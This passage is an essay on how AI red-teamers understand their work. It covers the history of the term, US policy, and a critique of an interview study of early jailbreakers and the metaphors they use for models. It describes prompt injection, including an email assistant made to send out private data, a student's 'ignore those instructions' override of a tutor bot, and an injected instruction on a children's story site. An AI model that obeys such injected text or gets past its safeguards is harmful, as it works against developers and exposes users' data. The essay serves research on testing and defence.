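# How AI red-teamers describe and understand their work

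## What red-teaming a language model is, and why its descriptions matter

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by acting as its adversary to find its failures. The term comes from military exercises, and computer-security professionals used it before AI companies did. In AI it usually means testing a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text) or a product built on one, such as a customer-service chatbot. The people who do this work (testers, for short) may be employees, contractors, competitors for prize money or unpaid hobbyists. They try to make the model misbehave before someone else does, on purpose or by accident.

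Testers disagree about what kind of activity red-teaming is. Some describe it as hacking, others as casting spells, persuading, searching a space, standing guard or moderating content. These descriptions imply different ideas of what a language model is, and possibly different ways of testing one.

### What a tester does

Suppose a developer builds a guessing game on a language model. In a standing instruction, the developer tells the model that the secret word is "marmalade" and that it must not reveal the word. The player sees only an empty text box. Whatever the player types there is a prompt, which is the text a language model responds to. The model also receives the developer's instruction as text.

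A tester tries to get the model to reveal the word. If asking outright fails, the tester might ask for a story in which the word would naturally turn up, collect small clues, or pretend to be the developer. Testing can be single-turn, with one message and one reply, or multi-turn, where the tester reads each answer before choosing the next message. If the model reveals the word, the tester records exactly what led to it and tells whoever maintains the game. That person might rewrite the instruction, retrain the model, or add a filter that blocks any reply containing the word. Then the tester starts again, since a filter that catches "marmalade" may well miss a disguised spelling.

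A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The guessing game is a milder case, because nobody trained the model to withhold the word "marmalade". A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction, overriding the instructions of the application's developer. A player who wins the game by typing text that the model mistakes for a new rule has used a prompt injection. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives a higher-stakes example of an office assistant that can read and send a company's email. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the assistant follows them and sends out private data.

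Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed a cybersecurity practitioner they call Gavin, who traced this weakness to language models' lack of separation between control and data. A model receives the developer's instructions and the user's input in the same text, so it can treat user input as if it were the developer's instructions.

Testers often sum up their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour. If 14 of 200 attempts extract the secret word, the rate is 7%. The figure is less objective than it looks, because someone must decide whether a reply that gives every letter but one counts as a success. When CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, more than half of the tools that could run tests offered an AI model to score replies. None explicitly provided for human scoring, and their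 documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI's scores were.

### From war games to chatbots

War games used red and blue for opposing sides before the term "red team" existed. *Kriegsspiel* (Kay, 2019) describes a tabletop war game from nineteenth-century Prussia in which red and blue counters stood for the opposing armies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the term to the US military, which used it for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games and simulations. The paper traces the red to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War. That may explain why red remained the enemy's colour, but not where the pair of colours came from. The defenders in such exercises are the blue team, and in computing that name now covers the people who defend or repair the system under attack.

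By the early 2000s the Pentagon's advisers used the term "red-teaming" much more broadly. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) covered surrogate adversaries, including teams that attacked computer systems, but also devil's advocates and advisory boards that offered independent judgement. Organisations set up all of these to challenge their own plans and assumptions. The chairmen of the task force wrote that red-teaming "at its essence is about the culture of an organization". They saw its purpose as improving the blue team's skills or solutions, not winning a contest. They listed several causes of failure, including a red team that misses the adversary's culture and produces a mirror image of its own side.

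In computer security, hackers largely filled this role. Singh and colleagues recount that governments and the press treated hackers as criminals in the 1980s, but that by 1998 the US Senate was inviting members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify on the need for better security. Companies hired many hackers to attack their systems. Professionals in this field distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, which measures the risks from exploitable weaknesses. A red team examines the organisation's staff and procedures as well as its machines.

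AI companies took up the practice before most people had used a chatbot. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In February 2022 Google DeepMind introduced automated red-teaming, in which software, in this case another language model, writes the attacks. That August, Anthropic reported on an exercise in which crowdworkers attacked its model, using their own judgement of what was harmful.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed who took part in red-teaming. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study from that winter, describes a rush of people sharing screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. People publicly reported failures within hours of each large company releasing a new model. The people taking part often called this jailbreaking, as Singh and colleagues note, while researchers framed it as red-teaming.

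The term entered US government policy on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often do this testing, and it often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with AI developers. The flaws it listed included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, "limitations" and the risk of misuse.

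This definition covers almost any defect, but "structured" and "in collaboration" suggest a company exercise and fit poorly with an outsider posting screenshots. The wording mattered because the order required developers of models that posed serious risks to share the results of their red-team safety tests.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked actions of the previous administration. His administration has since returned to testing, but according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the newer order relies on the voluntary cooperation of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

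### Where the borrowed term fits badly

A language model accepts and returns ordinary sentences, so most people who can read the language can see whether an attempt to jailbreak it worked. Removing a manufacturer's controls from a mobile phone, or altering a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it, takes specialist knowledge. Inie and colleagues regard language models as the first computer systems that people could hack through natural language without any particular computing knowledge. They cite a study of 92 people by Yu and colleagues in which users without specific training managed to jailbreak models, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. Beginners lack the vocabulary that security professionals pick up in training, so they have to find words for the activity somewhere else.

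Someone also has to judge what counts as a failure. This is already true in security, where professionals define a vulnerability by reference to a policy, stated or unstated, that an attacker could violate, and somebody has to choose the policy. But people argue all the time about whether a language model has failed, whereas nobody argues about whether a vault has failed when a burglar is standing in it.

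Singh and colleagues borrow an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models. A developer sets up a model as an algebra tutor and tells it to give hints, never the full solution. A student tells the model to ignore those instructions and work out the dimensions of a rectangular garden. If the model gives a complete, correct solution, it has failed. In a homework-checking product, the same solution would be what the developer wanted. Whether the solution is a failure depends on what the developer asked for, so reading it alone isn't enough to tell.

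One practitioner in the same study, Emily, defined model failures as cases where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened". This definition is sensible, but people disagree about what should happen. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era, which observers widely attributed to a hidden measure for reducing bias in images. Some people thought a model should not reproduce historical bias, while others thought that erasing it falsified history. Testers with these different views would have written different bug reports. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies rarely discuss how they decide what counts as harmful, or whether their own teams are the right people to decide.

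Sometimes there is no adversary. A chatbot may give false legal advice to a user who asked an honest question and then acts on the answer. Military and security red teaming offers much less guidance in such cases. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," a practitioner called Paras told Singh and colleagues.

Some security professionals conclude that much of this work should not be called red-teaming. Gavin reported that his colleagues look at tests for fairness or transparency and say "that's not really red-teaming". Another interviewee, Will, thought a lot of it was ordinary checking that companies should have finished before release, whereas red teams exist to look for what nobody has considered. They have a point, because if the work consists of typing prompts into a finished model, it leaves out most of what the Pentagon's advisers valued, which was the challenge to an organisation's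 own assumptions.

Singh and colleagues, by contrast, would rather keep the definition open while people experiment with methods. In its March 2023 documentation for GPT-4, OpenAI called for clearer terminology but continued to use "red teamers" for simplicity. The official name therefore does little to define what a tester should do, which leaves room for testers' own understanding of the work.

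### What a metaphor could do

A conceptual metaphor is a way of understanding one thing in terms of another, so that conclusions about the second carry over to the first. People who think of time as money talk of spending and saving it. The metaphor may also lead them to conclude that an idle afternoon is a loss, even though nothing about afternoons implies this.

Two testers at the guessing game might picture the model differently. The first thinks of it as a vault with the word inside, so they look for gaps, count getting past the barrier as success, and will probably recommend another barrier. The second thinks of it as an employee who knows the word and has orders to keep it secret, so they try charm, pressure or a plausible excuse, count winning the employee over as success, and will probably recommend clearer orders or better training. The second picture involves anthropomorphism, describing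 a machine as if it had human thoughts, wishes or feelings. Either tester might extract the word, but their methods and their advice to the developer would differ.

CSET uses a similar comparison to explain the threat model, a deliberate description of a system, its likely weaknesses and the people who might trigger them. A bank that fears cat burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank that fears smooth talkers gives its red team personnel files. Each choice makes some tests possible and rules out others, and carrying lockpicks may even expose a tester who is trying to talk their way in. A threat model is written down, so colleagues can challenge it, but a metaphor may shape testing in some of the same ways without anyone having chosen it.

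Inie and colleagues cite research on metaphors in general, which suggests that they can open up new approaches to a problem and can also influence reasoning without people noticing. This doesn't establish that metaphors influence testers, since someone who talks of spells and someone who talks of exploits could be typing identical prompts.

Red-teamers' descriptions of their work raise two questions that need separate answers. The first is what the descriptions reveal about how testers see language models. The second is whether the descriptions change how organisations arrange, teach, measure and reward the work.

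Interviews suit the first question because they record the words people choose and the reasons they give. Even so, Inie and colleagues are careful to report what participants "expressed", because that was the only data they had. They used grounded theory, which builds a theory from interviews or observations instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand, and which isn't designed to measure how common a view is. Essays, company reports and official orders record considered positions at a known date. But they are written for an audience, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that most of what the public knows about AI red-teaming comes from the industry's own promotional material.

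Observation shows more directly what red-teamers do. A researcher at a public event can see who takes part, what they try and what the organisers reward, but has to infer what the participants are thinking. This is presumably one reason Singh and colleagues combined observation of three such events with 26 interviews.

Only an experiment can isolate the effect of a description. Researchers would give comparable groups different descriptions of the same model, set them the same task and compare what they do. A difference in the results would be good evidence that the description mattered in that setting, but not that the effect lasts through months of practice or holds for other models. If the groups did not differ, that might only mean that a few sentences of instruction had not changed how participants already thought about language models.

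## What early testers called their work: 28 interviews from 2022 and 2023

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 testers between December 2022 and the end of January 2023. ChatGPT was a few weeks old when they began, and the people who made it misbehave had no agreed name for their work. The researchers posted a first version of the paper in November 2023, and *PLOS ONE* published the final version in January 2025. Derczynski explained in the IT University of Copenhagen's *New ITU research analyses attacks on Large Language Models* that attacking language models was a new human activity, and that people needed a definition and a description before they could talk about it.

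The researchers' definition has five parts. Some are supported by much better evidence than others, partly because of whom the researchers interviewed and how.

### How the researchers worked

The interviewers first approached the people who took part most in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking. At the end of each interview, they asked who else would be worth talking to, a method called snowball sampling. They stopped when further interviews added little to the categories they had built. This is a sensible way to find people in a scene that has no membership list, but people tend to recommend others they already know and follow.

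The participants' employers included Microsoft, Google and Scale AI, and their jobs included research scientist, penetration tester, game designer, artist and inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men, and ages ranged from the teens to the fifties. Half had a postgraduate degree, and a few had not finished college or had never started.

The interviews took place by video call and produced 1,603 minutes of recordings, an average of just under an hour each. Inie and Derczynski told participants at the start that they were looking at how people generate undesirable output, but did not explain the aims of the study until the end. In the first interview, talking about the activity in the abstract proved too vague, so they asked later participants to share their screens, attack a model and describe their thinking as they did it. Such demonstrations can bring out skills that people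 have trouble putting into words.

The analysis followed the usual steps of grounded theory. In the first, open coding, the researchers read the transcripts and attached short labels to passages that seemed to matter. They used 265 labels, including "flow", "magic", "black box" and "love", on more than 2,000 passages. In the second step, axial coding, they sorted the labels into 16 categories and a leftover group, and looked for relations between them, such as what leads people to attack models, what they then do, and what results. In the third, selective coding, they went back over the categories, labels and interviews and decided what belonged in the final theory.

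Inie and Derczynski coded the first three interviews together, then invited one of those interviewees to join them because they valued his knowledge of the social side of the subject. This was Stray, the paper's third author, whom the acknowledgements also thank as a participant. The three of them divided up ten more interviews, coded another two together and discussed their differences, and Inie coded the remaining 13 alone. Neither using a participant as an analyst nor having one person code nearly half the interviews is unusual in qualitative research, where the researcher's judgement is considered part of the method. But another team with the same recordings might have drawn the categories differently.

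### "A whole bag of words"

The interviewers asked each participant what they would call the activity. Sixty-one passages in the transcripts deal with its name, and these were the most common answers:

| Name | Participants who used it |
|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | 6 |
| Red teaming | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 4 |
| Gaming | 3 |
| Hacking, or prompt hacking | 3 |
| Jailbreaking | 2 |
| Exploitation of models | 2 |

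Many participants gave more than one name. Participants also came up with at least 18 others, including scrying, alchemy and spellcasting (from three people), as well as drier terms such as adversarial prompting, input testing and fairness evaluation. Instead of a word, one participant offered their own artwork, *Promptmancer*, in which a figure with a face like a black skull sits smoking a cigarette and moves shapes on a wall without touching them.

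Even the most popular name came from only six of the 28 people. Participant P22 said she would call it analysing, probing or experimenting, "just a whole bag of words like that". P24 liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models", though he noticed that it treated the model as a person. Some of these answers were probably improvised, since many people had never needed a name for what they were doing until a researcher asked for one. Each answer should not be taken as evidence of a settled theory of language models.

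Still, the names do not all refer to the same activity. For P28, prompt engineering meant getting a model to do what you want, while red-teaming meant getting it to do something that you want but its creators do not. By his definition, "prompt engineering", the most common name in the study, leaves out the adversary. Inie and colleagues make the same criticism and add that "engineering" suggests a plan. P07 said the work felt more like hacking, but "in the sense of hacking at something with a machete".

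### Five characteristics

The authors chose "red teaming", a term four participants had used, because they thought it fitted five characteristics they found in the interviews: the activity is limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual, a team effort, and requires what they call an alchemist mindset.

"Limit-seeking" means that testers look for the boundaries of what a model will do and try to cross them. Participants talked constantly about walls, barriers and guards, and P28 made much the same point when distinguishing prompt engineering from red-teaming. All the participants also used models for other purposes, such as learning about unfamiliar subjects or finding the perfect recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, but the analysis mostly leaves these uses out. Limit-seeking is the best supported of the five characteristics and the least surprising, given that the researchers had sought out people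 who demonstrated jailbreaks in public.

In the first version of the paper, Inie and colleagues called the "non-malicious" characteristic "vanilla attacks". They illustrated it with a remark by P23, who thought that fairly ordinary attacks, with no malware involved, did a lot of harm. That remark was about how much damage a simple attack can do, not whether the attacker means well. In the final version, they renamed the characteristic and replaced the remark with participants' statements that they had no wish to hurt anyone or break the law. They also acknowledged that participants were unlikely to tell researchers about anything illegal.

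The authors also argue that red-teaming is inherently non-malicious. Red teams imitate attackers on behalf of the defenders, and this study was about people who shared their jailbreaks openly. Someone who kept an attack secret in order to use it would not be red-teaming. This is a reasonable definition and matches military and security usage, but since it excludes malicious people from the start, it can't also be a finding about the people who jailbreak language models.

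The evidence that red-teaming is "manual" is even weaker. P23 said that he used "AI red teaming" for the manual process, which he thought different in spirit from red-teaming in cybersecurity. Otherwise the authors mainly explain that they were interested in manual work, and they cite several examples of automated red-teaming that already existed. Interviews only with people who work manually can't show that red-teaming has to be manual. The authors argue more persuasively that the work depends on experience that is hard to write down, and that some of the craft is lost when software takes over. That is a reason to value manual red-teaming, but people can accept it without making "manual" part of the definition. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who build and reuse collections of test prompts,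 and by then writing each attack by hand was clearly only one way of doing the job.

There is fairly good evidence for the "team effort". Participants borrowed ideas from each other all the time and were careful about credit. P10, who had written a widely read collection of jailbreaks, worried that the interviewers had the wrong idea about him and insisted that most of the examples were other people's and he had only gathered and analysed them. P19 compared the group chats to improvised theatre, where people keep playing with the same idea. Even professionals depended on this sharing of ideas. One member of a company red team recalled beginning with an academic framework, then starting over and doing what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for the past six months.

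It is less clear whether the participants were a team. A military red team has a commander, an assigned opponent and somebody waiting for its report, while these participants shared a hobby and a habit of posting screenshots. The paper acknowledges this, saying that they formed a team in effect even where no formal one existed. The recruitment method also matters, because someone who jailbroke models alone and told nobody would have been very hard to find through online discussions.

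The "alchemist mindset" is the most original of the five and the hardest to assess. Inie and colleagues use the term for testers who stop trying to explain why a model responds as it does, accept that the process is chaotic, and mix things together to see what happens. Their main example is P19, who enjoyed calling prompts spells and models demons, though he didn't claim that anything magical was going on. He traced the habit to Twitter group chats and to an old joke that machine learning is closer to alchemy than to science. He thought the language helped "to keep yourself honest", because it reminded him that he was playing with something he did not understand and discouraged him from believing his own hype.

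P19 also gave one of the more convincing answers in the study. The interview guide asked participants to imagine a toolbox and say what tools were in it. Several accepted the comparison, which is weak evidence that they thought in terms of tools, since the interviewer had supplied the idea. P19 argued that people usually know what a tool is for, whereas this was a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents. Because he rejected the interviewer's comparison, this picture is more likely to be his own.

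But other participants used ordinary experimental methods. P09 described a grid with attributes such as race, gender and age along one side and angles of attack along the other, so that a tester could see where a model failed more often. P26 wrote the hidden instructions himself so that he would know whether an attack had got past them. The paper introduces alchemy and magic as one way participants made sense of models, which seems right. A few lines later, it includes them in its definition of red-teaming, and by that definition P09's grid looks like a borderline case.

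### Why they did it

Most participants gave fun as a reason. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said P20. P13 tried to get a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Marvel's Drax, and was delighted when the model instead had them sit in the woods and discuss their feelings. He also challenged friends and family to games such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. Curiosity was a closely related reason. P07 would wonder whether a model would do something, then lose an hour or two to trial and error in what he called "a sort of a trance state".

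Many participants were worried as well as amused. P10 thought that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrongly believed he could keep increasingly powerful models under control, and wanted the public to see how quickly a clever opponent could get past the controls. He was interested in failures that showed a company could not stop its model from doing something it had tried to prevent, and did not much care whether the model said racist things. P18 similarly doubted that preventing offensive output had much theoretical importance, but thought it mattered commercially, for instance in customer service.

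Others took bias and offensive content more seriously, and P18 described a cultural divide in the field between people who worried about "murder bots" and people who worried about "racist bots". He found the quarrel silly because nobody knew how to fix either problem. Participants also judged a failure by who would be exposed to it. P13 saw little harm in a private chatbot being rude to the person who had provoked it. He was more concerned about a website that generated illustrated stories for children, where an injected instruction produced pictures of beheadings. How much the number of messages mattered depended on the failure. An insult is unlikely to shock a user who spent twenty turns goading the model into it, but revealing private information is still a privacy failure even if it takes twenty turns.

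Some participants had professional reasons. A few already worked on company red teams, P02 felt he had to understand the new models quickly to stay employable in his field, and P07 hoped someone would hire him to do this. Many mentioned the social credit of a popular post. One had reached about 100,000 people with ChatGPT's version of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. But the interviewers had asked directly about outside rewards, so it is hard to tell how many participants would have brought up their audience unprompted.

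A later survey gives some independent support for this picture of motives. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. The researchers counted any such attempt as jailbreaking, a much broader criterion than being among the most active jailbreakers on Twitter, so the survey provides little evidence about experts. But it suggests that playfulness was not peculiar to the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed. Wanting the information is also a motive that a study of enthusiasts could easily overlook.

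### A small scene with poor records

P19 described the whole community as "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter", but participants also named Reddit, TikTok and various Slack and Discord channels, including an invitation-only Slack for professional red-teamers from different companies. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. The community may have grown very quickly after the interviews, or P19 may have known only his own part of it. Either way, the interview sample probably leans towards groups like his, because it began with the most visible people and grew through their recommendations.

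The community was encouraging, and only P10 remembered any criticism of his posts; someone had told him that by publicising jailbreaks he was making them a new passion. Most participants had no system for tracking their prompts or the output, and many said they ought to have one. P01 kept progress in his head and in "notes and notes and notes". P13 used Apple Notes and discussion threads on the software site GitHub, and wished he were more disciplined. P06 was an exception and kept a spreadsheet that scored models against each other. There were no public standards for any of this, and most of what the community knew was in screenshots scattered around the internet.

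Poor records matter because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. P16 complained about people who regenerated a response a hundred times, got toxic output twelve times and announced that the model was 12% toxic. That figure describes one prompt on one occasion, and it is of little use to anyone else without a record of the prompt, the model version and the number of attempts.

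Testers relied on intuition instead of records. P14 said that much of his skill lay in "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Most of the amateurs spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and stopped when the output seemed good enough. Attacks also went out of date fast. Participants saw developers block approaches from week to week, and P28 wondered whether the familiar form of prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022. A detailed log of old prompts therefore loses value quickly, while a feel for how models tend to respond may carry over to the next model. However, the interview guide had asked participants what intuitions they would use if their tools failed.

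### Does the definition hold up?

The term "red-teaming" does not neatly fit the participants' work. The paper reports a consensus in the literature that red-teaming needs a target and is not open-ended, but it describes its participants' tinkering as generally open-ended. Its final version also describes red-teaming more broadly, as the semi-structured use of techniques to generate adversarial content, with results shared for the benefit of developers and the public. Yet most participants did it for fun, and most had no structured way of keeping track of what they did. For some of them, "playing with language models in public" would be at least as accurate a description.

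Institutions have kept the term "red-teaming" but changed much of its meaning. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition close to that of Biden's executive order, which fits the early hobbyists poorly. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, from the chip company NVIDIA, where Derczynski works, is a more telling case because it starts from the study. It repeats the five characteristics but makes one stricter, so that red-teaming is now "never malicious". Its formal definition, however, describes "systematically testing" models and the systems around them to identify vulnerabilities and risky behaviour, and does not mention manual work, a team effort or alchemists. A company that uses red-teaming to decide whether to release a model presumably wants a process it can schedule and document.

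The timing of the interviews explains part of this gap. The authors note that formal red teams for language models barely existed then, and that although a few participants belonged to one, most attacked models in their own time. The study therefore provides little evidence about red-teaming done under contract, with a client and a deadline. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a participant at an outsourcing firm described the job as "simulating adversarial hackers", which sounds much less like play.

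The small number of women is another limit, which the authors acknowledge. They approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. They suggest that the playful tinkering in the work may explain why they found so few women, since women in earlier studies expressed less interest in tinkering with technology. That may be so, but refusals also had a large effect. If all twelve had agreed, they would have made up a third of a sample of 36. The study doesn't show why eight declined, or whether they would have described the work in the same terms.

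Inie and colleagues answer the complaint that 28 people are too few by saying that their method is meant for discovery, not counting. They argue that one practitioner working in a certain way is enough to show that the work can be done that way, and that an unusual case can be as informative as a typical one. In the first version of the paper, they ask whether one very worried participant and one slightly worried participant make one and a half worried participants. Inie told Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, that measurement "is useless until you know what to measure".

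This is a good reply for the names, motives and habits. One person who says "scrying" is enough to show that a tester can think of the work as scrying. The reply is weaker for the definition, which has to state what the cases have in common, so a single exception like P09 counts against it. The paper also notes that later classifications of jailbreaks overlap heavily with its own. That supports its list of techniques, but a technique can be widespread whether it is used by an alchemist, an engineer or software.

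Inie also told Dolan that the more senior interviewees were, the more likely they were to include the arcane in their descriptions. If true, this would be one of the study's most interesting results, since one might expect experts to need magic less. But the paper gives no figures for this, and readers can't work them out because the researchers separated job titles from participant numbers to protect anonymity.

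## The metaphors testers used, and what each assumes about the model

Inie and colleagues marked the metaphors that participants used for attacking a model in 28 interviews from 2022 and 2023, and published 29 examples under eight headings. The phrases are the participants' own, but the headings, such as "model as fortress", are the researchers' interpretation. Participants mentioned walls and barriers more often than demons. The researchers report that the fortress was the most frequent metaphor, followed by the object in space.

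The table gives one phrase for each heading. The study does not state the tester's role under each metaphor, so the right-hand column is inferred from the phrases.

| The model as | A participant's phrase | The tester's role |
|---|---|---|
| Fortress | "Getting around the walls" (P10) | Intruder |
| Object in space | "get it to fall over" (P23) | Someone pushing it |
| Vehicle | "Steering the model" (P05) | Driver, hijacker or saboteur |
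| Landscape | "get stuck in the local maxima" (P26, on what to avoid) | Explorer |
| Material | "let's try to bend it" (P02) | Someone testing its strength |
| Deity | "Invoking GPT-3" (P20) | Worshipper |
| Cake | "Morality has been baked into this thing" (P13) | Someone working out the recipe |
| Captive or servant | "I'll force it to correct whatever it has done" (P08) | Overseer, or accomplice in an escape |

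Eight of the 16 participants the table identifies by number appear under more than one heading, so the headings do not divide the testers into schools of thought. P26 appears under three, because he talked about hijacking the model, pushing it towards an outcome and getting stuck in local maxima. P28's "boundary crossing" is under both fortress and landscape, since a boundary can be a wall or a line on a map. Most of these testers probably had no single picture of a language model, or had several and switched between them as needed.

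*Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025) summarises Lakoff and Johnson's theory that people understand abstract things through concrete experience. That would explain why six of the eight headings name something a person could touch. But some of the phrases may hardly be metaphors at all. "Backdoor" is a stock term in computer security, programmers "invoke" any function they run, and "gradient descent" is a mathematical procedure. A security professional who says "backdoor" isn't necessarily picturing a castle, so professional habit may explain some of the fortress metaphor's lead. A metaphor is better evidence of how somebody thinks when the speaker works it out in detail or corrects it.

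### Walls and ingredients

The fortress metaphor assumes that the model has an inside, an outside and something worth protecting, and that the tester is looking for a way in. Inie and colleagues think this metaphor strengthens the connection with red-teaming, and they use it themselves to explain that a red team wants to discover the back doors, not to take over the fortress.

A language model has no wall between the developer's instructions and everyone else's text. P13 talked about "the other side of the barrier", yet he also called this lack of separation a security hole that was "currently unfixable". A hole implies an existing wall, but P13 was describing a place where nobody had managed to build one. Developers have since trained models to give some instructions priority, which makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

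A tester who thinks of the model as a fortress may also forget its ordinary users. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) use a threat model that treats attackers and ordinary users separately. They score a defence as *V* = (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*, where *Q* measures security, *R* measures usefulness to ordinary users, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness. They suggest measuring *Q* by the attacker failure rate, which is the share of attackers who never succeed however many messages they send in a session, and *R* by the share of ordinary users who finish a session without the defence blocking anything.

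Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of attackers fail against a shop's chatbot and 95% of customers finish without being blocked. If the shop cares equally about both, λ is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.825. The shop then installs a stricter filter that stops 90% of attackers but lets only 60% of customers finish, and the score drops to 0.75. A tester who measures only break-ins would report an improvement. The customer figure can also overstate how well a defence serves customers, because Pfister and colleagues found that protections inside the model, such as extra standing instructions, can make its answers worse without blocking any request.

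The cake metaphor, unlike the fortress, describes where the developer put the protection. P02 first described an "ethics layer" that the developers had put on top of the model, then corrected himself and said they had baked it in. A filter that reads messages on their way in or out is a separate layer, which the developer can remove or replace without changing the model. Training changes the model itself, and nobody can take the result out afterwards. Pfister and colleagues note that traditional software has no equivalent of these internal defences. They can also make testing harder, because a filter usually replaces the answer with a standard refusal, while a model trained to be careful may just give a vaguer answer.

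But the cake metaphor mainly describes the developer's work. It leaves the tester little to do except examine the finished model and guess how it was made. It can also make the protection seem more evenly spread than it is. If morality were present throughout the model, rewording a request should make no difference, but many interviewees found that it did.

### Things to push, steer and bend

A simpler metaphor treats the model as an object in space that moves when the tester applies pressure. P15 described it moving into a corner, and P23 onto the floor. P22 also used the image of a corner, but in her version the model may back itself into one and the person writing the prompt helps it avoid doing so, which is closer to coaching than to attack.

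The conversation moves, though, while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same during a chat. Each reply depends on those weights and on the text so far. P10 complained that once a model had decided a story would contain werewolves, the only remedy was to undo the exchange until the werewolves were gone. P05 started new sessions to get a clean slate. The next user normally starts from the beginning too, although a tester who believes they have pushed the model itself into a corner might expect that user to find it there.

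The vehicle heading covers three quite different actions. P05 talked about steering, P26 about hijacking, and P17 about derailing the model's instructions. All three assume that somebody had already set a course. This assumption suits a customer-service chatbot with a narrow task. It also suits prompt injection rather well, since an attacker takes over a system that was working for someone else. It suits a general-purpose chatbot less well because people disagree about what such a chatbot is supposed to do. The metaphors also suggest a driver who might resist, but the developer wrote the instructions earlier and is usually absent during the attack.

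P02 wanted to bend the model and P19 to break it, as if it were metal or wood. Engineers test steel beams to find the load at which they fail, which is useful because similar beams fail at similar loads. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so its breaking point is at best an average. Producing a forbidden answer also leaves the model no weaker than before, whereas a snapped beam stays snapped. NVIDIA describes a tester who senses that a model is "close to yielding" and keeps pushing. The tester could be thinking of metal yielding under load or of a person yielding to pressure.

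The landscape metaphor comes almost entirely from P26 and is the most mathematical of the metaphors. Each possible prompt is a place on a map, and its height is how close the model's reply comes to the unwanted behaviour. The tester changes the prompt slightly and keeps the change if the reply is closer. A prompt that almost works, but that no small change improves, is a local maximum, a point higher than everything around it but lower than some peak further away. The tester then has to try elsewhere on the map. This search resembles gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, in which a program repeatedly changes the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the error. P26 even said that "prompts are model weights". He apparently saw rewriting a prompt as much like adjusting the model.

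This metaphor encourages patience and good notes, but it assumes that there is a slope to follow, so the tester can tell from the replies which way to go. If every reply is the same refusal, there is no slope. Changing one word may also alter the reply more than rewriting a whole paragraph, so it is unclear which prompts are close to each other. The landscape also changes whenever the developer updates the model.

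### Captives, servants and a missing person

The captive-or-servant metaphors give testers different roles. P08 would force the model to correct what it had done, as an overseer would with a servant. P25 found it difficult to get the model "to break out", which makes the tester an accomplice. The word "jailbreak" also suggests an escape, but it comes from mobile phones, which nobody thought wanted to be free. People jailbroke early iPhones to change the background image or use pirated software.

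Both roles assume that the model wants either to resist an order or to get out. One participant spoke of wanting to "subjugate these agents". Later in the interview he asked the researchers not to single him out as the person who had said it, and they removed even his participant number. He had evidently noticed what the word implied about the model or about him. The published text doesn't show whether it affected how he tested.

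None of the table's headings covers an ordinary person, although Inie and colleagues quote a clear example elsewhere in the paper. P14 said that he wrote as if for a diligent person with perhaps a high school education who could not ask questions. Like a patient manager, he would look at the result, work backwards from each problem and rewrite his directions more clearly. This comparison may be missing from the table because the table covers adversarial uses, and P14 was describing how to get good work out of a model. Inie made the adversarial version of the comparison when she told Dolan that language-model security is much closer to social engineering, the security profession's term for tricking people into giving access or information.

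A tester who pictures the model as a person may read more into a reply than is there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Mitchell's suggestion to replace "the AI system knows the answer" with the statement that its output contains the answer. Testers could write their reports in the same way. "The model confessed its instructions" implies that the instructions are real, because people who confess are usually thought to be telling the truth. "The reply contained what looked like instructions" makes it clear that somebody still has to check. The same paper discusses researchers who compare large models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies instead of minds. None of the eight headings resembles these. A tester who pictured a library would probably ask what was in the collection and who could borrow it before asking whether the librarian could be persuaded.

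### Summoning and binding

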